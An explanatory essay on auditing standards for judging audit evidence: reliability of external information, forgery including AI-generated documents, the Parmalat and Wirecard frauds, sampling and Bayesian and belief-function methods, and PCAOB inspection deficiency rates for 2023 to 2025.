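A bank statement comes from outside the company, but the auditor often receives it from the company's staff. It is then less reliable than one sent directly by the bank, because someone at the company could have changed the file. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments, which first apply to most companies' 2026 accounts, added paragraph .10A to AS 1105 to address this risk. The paragraph covers information that the company received from outside and gave to the auditor in electronic form, such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders.

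The auditor first has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor then either tests the information for modifications and evaluates their effect, or tests the controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) shows how this might work for bank data. An auditor is testing whether a company's sales occurred by comparing recorded revenue with customer payments. The auditor has rated the risk of misstatement as moderate and found no fraud risks. The company supplies the payment data, which arrives daily through an automated feed from its bank. The company's software converts the feed into a different format before storing it, so the auditor decides that the data needs testing.

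In one version of the example, the auditor compares a selection of receipts in the converted data with electronic bank statements that the auditor has already evaluated while auditing cash. The auditor finds no differences and concludes that the data is reliable. In the other version, the auditor tests the company's controls over the feed and the conversion and finds that they work.

The comparison with bank statements depends heavily on that earlier evaluation. In the example, the company downloads the statements from its online banking portal. If a manager had edited both the statements and the converted data to show the same invented receipts, the two would agree. The auditor could rule this out by getting the statements directly from the bank, or by watching an employee log in to the bank's site and download them again.

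The size of the selection also matters, but the staff guidance does not specify one. If someone had altered 1 percent of the receipts, a random selection of 40 would contain none of them about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). In the wholesaler's case, comparing the monthly totals would also be sensible, since extra receipts would push the total in the data above the total on the bank statement.

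Auditors do not always have to test separately whether someone modified the information. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the board will not treat omitting this test as a breach if the auditor concludes that there is at most a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. The auditor bases this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other procedures.

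The PCAOB staff's example of a remote possibility involves PDF invoices for a large number of small operating expenses. The risk is low, none of the many suppliers is a related party, and the company stores the invoices as it receives them. The staff conclude that the auditor need not test the PDFs separately for changes. This saves work, but the small size of each invoice is only partly reassuring. At the wholesaler, 2,000 fake invoices for $150 each would total $300,000, well above its materiality threshold, so the auditor would need some reason to think that nobody was producing them in bulk.

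Sometimes the main procedure makes a further check for modifications unnecessary. In another of the staff's examples, the auditor recalculates a company's income tax using a file of tax rates that the company compiled. The auditor compares the rates with those on the tax authorities' websites, which tests both the tax calculation and the file.

According to the AUASB, the IAASB's August draft would treat outside information as produced by the company if the company has processed it or incorporated it into its own system. The auditor would then have to consider its accuracy and completeness, as with a report from the sales ledger.

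### Outside sources and company experts

Information can also come from what ISA 500 calls external information sources, which are outsiders that publish information for many users, such as a central bank, a stock exchange or a pricing service. The wholesaler might use a trade association's published price index to estimate what its older bicycles are worth. If the wholesaler paid the same association to value its stock, the association would be acting as management's expert, and the auditor would have to examine the association's work more closely.

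A company can influence some outside sources more than others. An association that publishes one index for hundreds of companies has little reason to distort it for the wholesaler, but it might want to please a client who is paying for a private valuation. The XRB lists the company's ability to influence the information among the factors that auditors may need to consider. Others include the source's authority and track record, the methods behind the figures, any disclaimers, and whether other information contradicts the figures.

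How much an auditor needs to check information from an outside source depends on the risk and on the source. If a central bank is the only provider of an inflation rate, the auditor may just check the figure against the bank's website. For a less credible source, the auditor may need to compare the information with another source or ask how the provider produced it. An auditor who has no adequate basis for judging the information, and can't get enough evidence any other way, may have to report a limitation on the scope of the audit.

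ISA 500 requires the auditor to evaluate the competence, capabilities and objectivity of an expert whose work the company used in preparing its accounts, to the extent that the significance of the work makes this necessary. Competence is the expert's level of skill, and capability is the ability to use that skill in the circumstances, which a lack of time or resources may limit. Objectivity concerns bias and conflicts of interest. The auditor can't ordinarily regard an expert employed by the company as more objective than its other employees.

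The auditor also has to understand the expert's work and decide whether it is appropriate evidence for the assertion, because even a well-qualified expert may start from bad data. Suppose a respected surveyor values the wholesaler's warehouse at $1,200 per square metre. The wholesaler says the floor area is 5,000 square metres, so the surveyor arrives at $6 million. If the real area is 4,000 square metres, the warehouse is worth $4.8 million at the same rate, and an honest surveyor has overvalued it by $1.2 million because the company supplied the wrong area.

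To catch this kind of error, the PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of company data that the expert used and evaluate the expert's methods and significant assumptions. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the expert's work is more important, the risk is higher, the expert is less skilled, or the company has more power over the expert's conclusions.

### Parmalat and Wirecard

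Auditors' preference for outside evidence failed at Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that collapsed in December 2003. Its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, claimed to hold €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion at the time) in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. In a complaint that month, the SEC alleged that Bonlat's auditors had certified its 2002 accounts on the basis of a false bank confirmation. Someone had forged the confirmation, and neither the account nor the assets existed.

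The auditors, from Grant Thornton's Italian firm, followed the first generalisation and sought confirmation from an independent bank. But according to press reports at the time, they sent their request through Parmalat's own mail, which would have let the company intercept it and supply the answer. The letter had Bank of America's name on it but hadn't come from the bank, so what looked like external evidence was from inside the company.

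Wirecard, a German payments company, said it had €1.9 billion in bank accounts that trustees held on its behalf. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 financial statements because it could not confirm that the money existed. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held it, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said Wirecard was not a client and the account documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

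Wirecard had said much of the cash was in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that, in the audits for 2016 to 2018, EY had not checked directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. EY called the affair an elaborate and sophisticated fraud involving several parties around the world. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in those audits, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

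The trustee was outside Wirecard but not independent of it, since it was acting for Wirecard. It didn't hold the money, so it could only pass on what the records of the bank, OCBC, supposedly showed. An auditor applying the XRB's factors would have asked how much influence Wirecard had over the trustee, and whether OCBC, a better source for the same fact, was available.

Even a reply from a bank can mislead if the person who writes it is part of the fraud. The Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the false Wirecard documents. For very large balances, auditors can guard against this by finding the bank's contact details independently and asking its head office, so that a dishonest company would need help from more than one bank employee.

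Neither case is a good reason to prefer internal evidence. If Parmalat's auditors had reached Bank of America themselves, the bank could have told them that the account did not exist. The PCAOB has since tightened its rules on cash, and for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors generally have to confirm cash held by others or directly access information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains.

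### Forged and AI-generated documents

The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in document authentication (AS 1105.09). But if conditions suggest that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling the auditor, the auditor must change the planned procedures or add new ones and consider the effect on the rest of the audit. So an auditor is not at fault merely for missing a skilful forgery, but can't ignore a bank statement whose figures don't add up.

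The international standards used to express this more generously. Australia's ASA 240, issued by the AUASB, keeps the older wording that an auditor "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless there is reason to believe otherwise. The revised ISA 240, which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, drops that sentence from the requirement but still requires auditors to investigate further when they have grounds for suspicion. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the board removed language that could undermine professional scepticism.

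The August drafts would also remove the phrase about accepting documents as genuine from ISA 200, the standard on the auditor's overall objectives. The draft of ISA 500 would state that auditors need not consider the authenticity of every record. These changes are compatible because removing the default permission to accept documents as genuine does not oblige auditors to authenticate each one.

An auditor's duty to investigate depends on suspicion. Willoughby's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* lists signs that can raise it, such as fonts and formatting that differ from other documents from the same source, copies in place of originals, and electronic files edited after they were supposedly completed. These signs help catch someone who has changed a number in a genuine PDF, but they are less useful against a document that an AI system has generated from scratch, which can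 have consistent fonts and a plausible layout. The file's dates may also be correct if the forger created it on the right day.

Such forgeries are already turning up in expense claims. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that, according to AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, AI-generated receipts made up about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, compared with none the year before. AppZen benefits from concern about the problem, and its figure covers only detected fakes. The figure also describes employees' receipts, so it doesn't measure how often companies forge invoices or bank statements for an audit. But the techniques are the same, and making a convincing invoice now takes very little skill.

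As forgery gets easier, auditors become more likely to see a convincing document even when the claim behind it is false. In the bank example, suppose that better tools raised a dishonest director's chance of producing a convincing PDF from 50 to 90 percent. Seeing the PDF would then lower the auditor's suspicion only from 10 percent to about 9.3 percent. The direct letter from the bank would be as strong as before, provided the auditor could still be sure it came from the bank.

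Software that looks for signs of AI generation may help, but it can miss fakes and flag genuine documents. Auditors usually do better to look for consequences of the transaction that a forger would find harder to invent. If a wholesaler claims to have bought $80,000 of bicycles, the auditor can ask the supplier to confirm the sale, obtain the bank's record of the payment, and check that a carrier delivered the goods. A fake supplier might confirm the sale and receive the money, so the auditor should also find out who owns the supplier.

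## Sufficiency: how much evidence is enough and how pieces combine

An auditor who checks an $80,000 purchase with the supplier, the bank and the carrier has three pieces of evidence. Whether three are enough is a question of sufficiency, which the international and American standards both define as the measure of the quantity of audit evidence. Neither sets a required number, but according to the XRB and the PCAOB, the quantity needed depends on the risk that the accounts are wrong and on the quality of the evidence.

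Higher risk calls for more evidence. If the wholesaler sells $3,000 of bicycles to a shop it has supplied for ten years, an invoice and a matching payment may be enough. If it records a $500,000 sale to an unknown company in the last week of December, the auditor should also find out who owns the customer and whether the bicycles arrived. The better the evidence, the less the auditor needs, so one letter directly from the bank can support the cash balance better than many internal memos.

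The PCAOB tells auditors that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. The XRB is less firm, saying only that more evidence "may not" compensate for it.

Auditors may consider time and cost when deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. But under ISA 200, they may not omit a procedure that has no alternative just because it is difficult or expensive.

### The audit risk model

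To plan how much work to do, auditors often split the risk of material misstatement into two parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises in the first place, ignoring the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent the error or to catch it in time. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5 percent, and puts inherent risk at 100 percent and control risk at 50 percent, then detection risk can be at most

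0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10

The auditor can therefore accept a one-in-ten chance that the procedures will miss a material error. If the controls turn out to be useless, control risk rises to 100 percent and the acceptable chance falls to one in twenty. The auditor would then need larger samples or better evidence.

The formula's 5 percent is a share of all audits, so the risk to someone reading a clean opinion is higher. Of 100 companies with the risks above, 50 would have a material error that got past their controls. The auditor would catch 45 of these errors and miss five, which gives the 5 percent. If the auditor raised no false alarms, 55 companies would get a clean opinion, and five of those opinions, or about 9 percent, would be wrong.

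The formula can also lead auditors to estimate each factor separately, even though the factors can be linked. A finance director who overrides the controls may forge the supporting documents too, which makes detection risk highest when the controls have failed. An auditor who estimates detection risk from experience with honest mistakes will set it too low for fraud.

### What a sample can support

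Auditors can examine every item, choose specific items or take a sample. Examining every item makes sense when there are only a few large items, or when software can check the whole list. Choosing specific items, such as every payment above $50,000, is efficient, but both boards forbid auditors from projecting the results onto the untested items. If 30 payments make up 70 percent of the money spent and all 30 are correct, the test provides no evidence about the other 30 percent.

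Sampling allows a conclusion about the whole list. Suppose the auditor picks 60 payments at random and finds two signatures on every one. If the true rate of exceptions is p, the chance of finding none in 60 is roughly (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance is 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

An auditor who finds no exceptions in a sample of 60 can be 95 percent confident that the exception rate is no higher than about 4.9 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one exception in such a sample more than 95 percent of the time. Auditors can estimate this limit quickly by dividing 3 by the sample size (3 ÷ 60 = 5 percent). Srivastava, Dutta and Johns (1996) report in *An Expert System Approach to Audit Planning and Evaluation* that several big audit firms had their staff rate each item of evidence on the scale behind this shortcut, where a factor of 3.0 means 95 percent confidence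 with no errors expected.

Sixty payments without an exception do not prove that the control always works. One exception among the 60 would raise the upper limit on the control's failure rate to about 7.7 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 payments with no exceptions.

The calculation applies only to the list the auditor sampled. The clerk's report in the earlier example listed 400 payments and left out 60. A limit of 4.9 percent would allow about 19 exceptions among the 400. If none of the missing 60 had two signatures, there could be 79 exceptions in 460 payments, or 17 percent.

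### When more evidence helps

Bayes' rule shows why quantity cannot always replace quality. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the balance the wholesaler reports for a large customer is materially misstated. The auditor writes to the customer for confirmation. A clean confirmation, meaning a reply that agrees with the ledger, has a probability of 0.10 if the balance is misstated and 0.95 if it is correct. These numbers are only illustrative. After a clean confirmation, the chance of misstatement is

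(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.6 percent

A second clean confirmation, equally good and independent of the first, would lower the chance to about 0.3 percent. The two are independent if whatever might have made the first reply false would not also make the second false.

Now suppose the same forger wrote both letters and would always repeat the first answer. The second letter is then certain to agree with the first whether or not the balance is misstated, so the chance of misstatement stays at 2.6 percent, even after 20 letters.

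Most pieces of evidence are only partly independent of each other. Two employees of the customer might reply separately but look up the balance in the same faulty system. If the first reply misses a misstatement, the second might miss it 70 percent of the time, instead of the 10 percent expected if the replies were independent. A second reply confirming the balance would then lower the chance of misstatement only from 2.6 to about 1.9 percent. The same problem arises when AI reviewers that tend to make the same mistakes check the same work.

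Weak pieces of evidence can still add up if they are independent. Ten such documents, each with a probability of 0.70 if the balance is misstated and 0.95 if it is correct, would together reduce the chance of misstatement from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent, lower than the single confirmation does. This supports the XRB's cautious "may not". The PCAOB's "cannot" is right when evidence of the same type all shares the same flaw, as it often does.

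Auditors sometimes respond to a biased estimation process by testing more of its output, which doesn't remove the bias. In the experiment reported in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, 33 percent of senior auditors from the Big 4 firms did this. If the wholesaler's software leaves out January returns when it estimates refunds, testing 200 estimates instead of 50 will mostly show that it does so consistently. The auditor needs a different source, such as the warehouse's own record of returned bicycles.

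The strength of a single piece of evidence is the ratio of its two probabilities. For the clean confirmation this is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, so the reply is 9.5 times as likely if the balance is correct as if it is wrong. This ratio is called a Bayes factor, and *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, by Derks, de Swart and colleagues, proposes it as a measure of statistical evidence in auditing. It usefully separates what the test contributed from what the auditor believed beforehand. But someone still has to supply the two probabilities, and outside statistical sampling they are usually rough guesses.

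### Corroboration

According to the XRB text, consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. For example, a supplier's statement may increase the auditor's confidence in the wholesaler's own purchase ledger.

Counting documents is a bad way to measure corroboration. A wholesaler's software may produce a sales order, an invoice and a ledger entry from a single line that a clerk typed, so the three records will agree even if the clerk invented the sale. A carrier's delivery record is stronger evidence than a fourth printout because the carrier had to do something to create it.

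Claims about what managers intend to do are the hardest to corroborate, because no outsider can confirm what they have in mind. Suppose the wholesaler's managers say they will sell an old warehouse within a year, and the accounting treatment depends on it. The XRB suggests considering whether they have carried out such plans before, what reasons they give, and whether they are able to complete this one. If they announced the same sale in each of the last three years, the auditor has reason to doubt the plan.

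Two letters from one source add little to each other as evidence for the same claim, but one good letter can support two claims at once. Auditors therefore have to consider whether they are combining evidence for one claim or for several. *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence* (Srivastava, 1995) describes a set of customer confirmations that gives 0.9 support to the existence of the debts and 0.9 to their valuation. Treating these as independent gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 support for both claims together. The right figure is 0.9, because both claims depend on the same letters and have support if the letters are good.

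### Theories of audit evidence

Scholars sought a general theory of audit evidence long before these calculations became common. In *The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961), Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf treated an audit as a series of propositions to prove, and distinguished evidence that compels belief from evidence that merely persuades. Auditors usually have to rely on persuasive evidence, and ISA 200 still describes most audit evidence as persuasive. Yoshihide Toba made the approach more formal in a 1975 article in *The Accounting Review*. Toba argued that the auditor's opinion rests on many smaller propositions, each needing its own support. Modern auditors do much the same when they break the accounts into assertions.

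Neither work settled how to express the strength of support in numbers. In 1990 Glenn Shafer, a statistician, and Rajendra Srivastava, an accounting professor, argued that probability cannot fully describe the uncertainty in audit evidence. They preferred belief functions, a theory Shafer had developed from the work of Arthur Dempster, another statistician.

Belief functions separate ignorance from disbelief. With ordinary probabilities, an auditor who gives an assertion a 0.6 chance of being true must give it a 0.4 chance of being false. Srivastava and colleagues describe an auditor with moderate evidence for an assertion and none against it. A belief function can assign 0.6 to "true" and 0 to "false", and leave the remaining 0.4 uncommitted because the auditor has no evidence of an error but hasn't done enough work to rule one out.

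The theory also defines the plausibility of a claim, or how far it remains possible, as 1 minus the belief in its opposite. In this example, the plausibility of an error is 0.4 even though the belief in one is 0. This helps to explain the use of 100 percent for inherent risk in the audit risk model. An auditor who uses this figure rarely thinks the accounts are certain to be wrong, and usually means that there is no evidence yet that they are right. The figure is therefore reasonable as a plausibility, though it would be absurd as a probability. A Bayesian could reply that 100 percent is a deliberately cautious upper limit, which also fairly describes how auditors use it.

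### Combining evidence with belief functions

Belief functions combine independent evidence by Dempster's rule. If two items each give 0.7 support to an assertion and nothing contradicts it, each leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Together they leave 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 uncommitted, so the combined support is 0.91. Srivastava and Shafer (1993), in *Integrating Statistical and Non-Statistical Audit Evidence Using Belief Functions*, use this rule to plan an audit of 1,000 stock items recorded at $500 each. The auditor already has 0.7 support from analytical procedures and a review of the accounting system, so the sample must provide another 0.7 to reach the desired 0.91.

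The auditor will tolerate an average error of $25 per item, expects values to vary with a standard deviation of $75, and accepts a 20 percent risk of wrongly rejecting a correct balance. The formula then gives a sample of

(75 ÷ 25)² × (1.28 + 1.55)² ≈ 72 items

The 1.28 comes from the 20 percent risk and the 1.55 from the desired support of 0.7. In the example, the 72 items are worth $485 on average, with a standard deviation of $80. The average is within the $25 tolerance by only $10, so the sample gives 0.43 support instead of 0.7. The combined figure is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.43 ≈ 0.83, below the 0.91 the auditor wanted.

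Srivastava and Shafer list several options at this point, including taking a larger sample, adjusting the accounts and refusing to give a clean opinion. They calculate that reducing the recorded value by $4.61 per item would be just enough to bring the support up to the target. That adjustment is somewhat suspect because the sample suggests that the average recorded value is $15 too high. An auditor would do better to find out why the items are worth less than the books show.

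Dempster's rule can also combine evidence for a claim with evidence against it. If one item gives 0.6 support to an assertion and another gives 0.3 to its opposite, the product of the two, 0.18, represents a contradiction. The rule discards it and scales up the rest, leaving about 0.51 for the assertion, 0.15 against it and 0.34 uncommitted.

### Objections to belief functions

Much of the criticism concerns this discarding step. Yen's *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013, first published in 1987) calls Dempster's rule the most controversial part of the theory but defends its use. The best-known counter-example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In an accounting version, two experts examine an unexplained difference in the wholesaler's cash. One gives 0.99 to a delay at the bank, the other gives 0.99 to a typing error, and each gives the remaining 0.01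 to theft. Theft is the only explanation they both support, so the rule discards everything else and theft becomes certain. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, generalises the example and finds that the shared explanation becomes certain however little support each expert gives it, provided neither gives it zero.

Defenders of Dempster's rule usually reply that nobody should apply it to sources in such strong conflict without first questioning them. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that the theory gives no way to tell beforehand when the result can be trusted. The example is also a little unfair to belief functions. Each expert gave zero to the other's preferred explanation, and Bayes' rule would lead to the same conclusion if their numbers were used as likelihoods. The auditor should question those zeros before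 concluding that there was a theft.

*Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013), another paper from 1987, raises a deeper objection. A spy reports whether the enemy will attack, using one of two codes that someone picked at random. The message is BANANA, which means "no attack" under one code (probability 2/3) and "unable to tell" under the other (probability 1/3). The belief in no attack is therefore 2/3.

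Laskey then changes the second code so that BANANA can mean either "no attack" or "unable to tell". The belief function stays the same, because BANANA under that code still does not establish that there will be no attack. But a spy who had seen that there would be no attack would now send BANANA under either code. For a Bayesian, the message multiplies the odds that the spy saw "no attack", as opposed to being unable to tell, by 2 in the original story and by 3 in the changed one, so the two answers must differ. Laskey's example shows that belief functions can ignore a real difference in how the evidence arose. This is awkward for auditors, who are supposed to consider such differences.

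In the retrospective *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls another complaint. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has a formal definition of independence, while Shafer could offer only intuition about when two bodies of evidence are separate. Shafer replies that Bayesians also have to judge whether to apply their theory to a particular case. This seems right about auditing, since Parmalat's auditors could not have learned from either theory that the company could intercept their mail.

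Shafer considers belief functions well suited to auditing because most audit evidence does not come from statistical models, and auditors have to combine many different kinds of it. But someone still has to supply the numbers. When Srivastava and colleagues applied the method to a health care provider's unpaid bills, they calculated an overall support of 0.957 from one experienced auditor's judgements. They acknowledge that setting such inputs needs empirical research. Bayesian methods have the same weakness, but they have the advantage of requiring the auditor to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

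### When sources conflict

Suppose the wholesaler's ledger shows that a bicycle shop owes $40,000, and the shop replies that it owes $25,000. Averaging the two figures would not help, because the shop probably doesn't owe $32,500. Paragraph 11 of ISA 500 and AS 1105.29 require the auditor to resolve such a conflict. Both rules also apply when the auditor doubts that information is reliable, even if nothing contradicts it.

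The shop may have sent a $15,000 payment that had not arrived by the year end, returned some of the bicycles, or never ordered them. Each explanation should leave different traces, so the auditor can look for a payment in January, a return in the warehouse's records, or a signed delivery note for the disputed bicycles. A late payment would explain the difference without any error in the ledger, but an invented sale would cast doubt on the same employee's other sales and on anything that employee had told the auditor.

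Conflict between sources is often strong evidence. With the earlier probabilities for the customer balance, and assuming the customer always replies, the probability of a reply that disagrees with the ledger is 0.90 if the balance is misstated and 0.05 if it is correct. Such a reply would raise the chance of misstatement from 20 percent to about 82 percent. An auditor who attributes it to customer error without checking ignores the most informative result of the test.

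According to the XRB, disagreement can also show that one of the sources is unreliable, for instance when managers and internal auditors answer the same question differently. If information conflicts with the auditor's final conclusion on a significant matter, ISA 230 requires the auditor to document how they dealt with the inconsistency. The auditor may still decide to accept the ledger's version over the shop's, but a later reviewer must be able to see why.

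### When the evidence cannot be obtained

Some evidence is unavailable. A flood may have destroyed the invoices, or a customer may never reply. The auditor first looks for other evidence, such as copies from suppliers or payments after the year end. If no other procedure provides enough evidence, the auditor has a limitation of scope and must consider its effect on the opinion under ISA 705.

Under that standard, auditors distinguish between accounts they know are wrong and accounts they cannot check. They also judge whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means that it affects much of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

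| Reason for changing the opinion | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for the stated problem. If the flood destroyed only the records for $300,000 of stock, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. If it also destroyed most of the sales and purchase records, the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts as a whole are wrong, which a lack of evidence cannot justify.

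Like belief functions, the table separates disbelief from ignorance. Srivastava and Shafer suggest that an auditor who falls short of the target in their stock example might give a qualified or an adverse opinion. But their calculation gives zero support to the claim that the stock is misstated, so a qualified opinion or a disclaimer would fit the numbers better if the auditor could get no further evidence.

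When managers cause the limitation, for example by forbidding the auditor to contact a customer, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask them to lift it. If they refuse, the auditor must normally raise the matter with those who oversee them and see whether other procedures could provide the evidence. If these fail and the possible effect is material and pervasive, the auditor must resign from the audit if that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

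## How well auditors judge evidence in practice

Auditing standards require enough good evidence, but they mostly leave auditors to decide how good a particular piece is and when to stop looking. There are two main ways to find out how well they decide. Regulators review the files of finished audits, and researchers give auditors an invented case, vary one or two details between groups, and compare the answers.

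Each year PCAOB inspectors review parts of several hundred audits after the auditors have issued their opinions. If they conclude that a firm did not have sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion, they describe the audit in Part I.A of their published report on the firm. Other breaches of the standards, such as failing to make a required communication to the company's audit committee, go into Part I.B, and apparent breaches of the independence rules go into Part I.C. The deficiency rate that news reports usually quote is the share of inspected audits in Part I.A.

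### Inspection results from 2023 to 2025

The deficiency rate for all firms rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 46 percent in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). By 2025, when inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits and visited 143 firms, the rate had halved to 23 percent, according to Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

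The table below gives the rates by type of firm. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose American firms audit about 80 percent of the US stock market by value. The 2023 rates come mainly from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the 2023 rates for BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two American firms in global networks. The rest of the rates are from Jha, whose 2024 figures are sometimes slightly lower than the staff's first estimates.

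| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (US) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO (US) | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton (US) | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

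The American Big Four do much better than everyone else, and non-US firms outside the global networks do worst. But firms in a network don't always do better than firms outside one. In 2025 BDO and Grant Thornton had almost twice the deficiency rate of the annually inspected American firms outside the networks.

Inspectors describe mistakes auditors make in judging the relevance, reliability and sufficiency of evidence. In the PCAOB staff's examples, one team tested a control partway through the year but did nothing to check whether it was still working at year end, not even ask. Another used software to analyze a company's revenue and noticed that some of the data was unrelated to revenue, but didn't consider how this affected the test. At Deloitte, auditors tested too small a sample of one business unit's revenue, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).

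Ho and Flook report that the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025 concerned estimates and the testing of data or reports. An estimate is a figure that depends on managers' assumptions, such as the share of a bank's loans that borrowers will never repay. In the earlier example of the clerk's payment report, the auditor had the second problem, relying on a list without checking that it was complete.

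### What the rates can show

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rates may exaggerate how often ordinary audits fail. The inspectors also pick some audits at random, which allows a comparison. In 2023, according to the PCAOB staff, 39 percent of the random picks and 40 percent of the risk-based ones ended up in Part I.A, so choosing by risk hardly made a difference. In 2024 the staff expected 19 percent of the random picks and 37 percent of the risk-based ones to end up there, which is much more consistent with risk-based selection raising the rates.

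A single firm has too few randomly selected audits to prove much about its deficiency rate. Inspectors reviewed 64 Deloitte audits in 2025 and put three in Part I.A, all selected for risk. None of the 12 randomly selected audits was deficient. By the sampling formula used earlier for payments, finding no deficiencies in 12 audits gives 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 22 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22). Deloitte's true rate is probably much lower, but 12 audits are too few to show that.

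Inspectors also read only parts of each audit, usually the difficult ones, so a clean inspection is weak evidence about the parts they skipped. They sometimes look at more routine areas that they have seldom reviewed before, and found deficiencies in 15 percent of these in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. The PCAOB warns that its inspected audits are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

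A deficiency means that the auditor had no adequate basis for saying the accounts were right, though they may still have been. Inspectors usually can't determine whether they were, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its managers or books. After a finding, the audit firm often does more work, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover a misstatement.

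The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's advocacy group, emphasises in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That total matches the number of audits inspected at the six largest American firms, about 39 of which were deficient, so roughly one deficient audit in 39 led to a restatement.

This is some comfort to investors, but it is weak evidence that the audits were good. Investors pay for auditors to find material errors, and most companies' accounts would have none even without an audit. If one company in ten would publish materially wrong accounts without an audit, nine in ten would still publish accurate ones after an audit that tested nothing.

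### Doubts about the 2025 improvement

The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in one year. EY's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB staff had attributed the smaller improvement in 2024 to changes such as more in-person work, better training of junior staff and closer supervision.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), questions whether audits improved that much. It calculates that a fall as large as the Big Four's would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. The calculation assumes that inspected audits are chosen at random, and most are not, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The fall more likely came from changes in the audits, in how inspectors chose and judged them, or in which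 findings the PCAOB published.

The post suggests the last of these. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and some politicians have tried to abolish it. In 2025 all four firms' inspection reports carried the same date, but the 2026 reports were dated from 21 May to 22 July. Firms may have used the extra time to persuade the board or the SEC to remove findings, though the post presents this as speculation.

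The dates are not very strong evidence of political interference. A firm and the inspectors might argue for weeks over a finding that the inspectors had got wrong, which would delay the report just as much. The new chair took office in February 2026, too late to influence the 2025 fieldwork but early enough to influence the final reports.

The pattern across firms doesn't settle the matter either. The annually inspected American firms outside the networks improved even more than the Big Four, from 52 percent to 18 percent. Favouritism towards the largest firms would not explain that, though more lenient inspections of everyone might. But the rate for non-US members of global networks rose slightly, which counts somewhat against general leniency.

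Audit regulators elsewhere have not seen the same improvement. In a 2025 survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, findings rose by one percent over 2024, which the forum called a "troubling trend", according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Regulators in different countries inspect different audits in different ways, so these results don't show that the American figures are wrong. According to Jha, the PCAOB's chair says the board is still trying to identify what produced its results, so for now the 8 percent is better evidence of what inspectors reported than of how well the Big Four judge evidence.

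### Experiments on weighing sources

Even a perfectly reliable deficiency rate would not distinguish auditors who misjudge a document from those who know it needs checking but run out of time. Experiments can separate these failures because every participant sees the same case and has the same chance to think about it.

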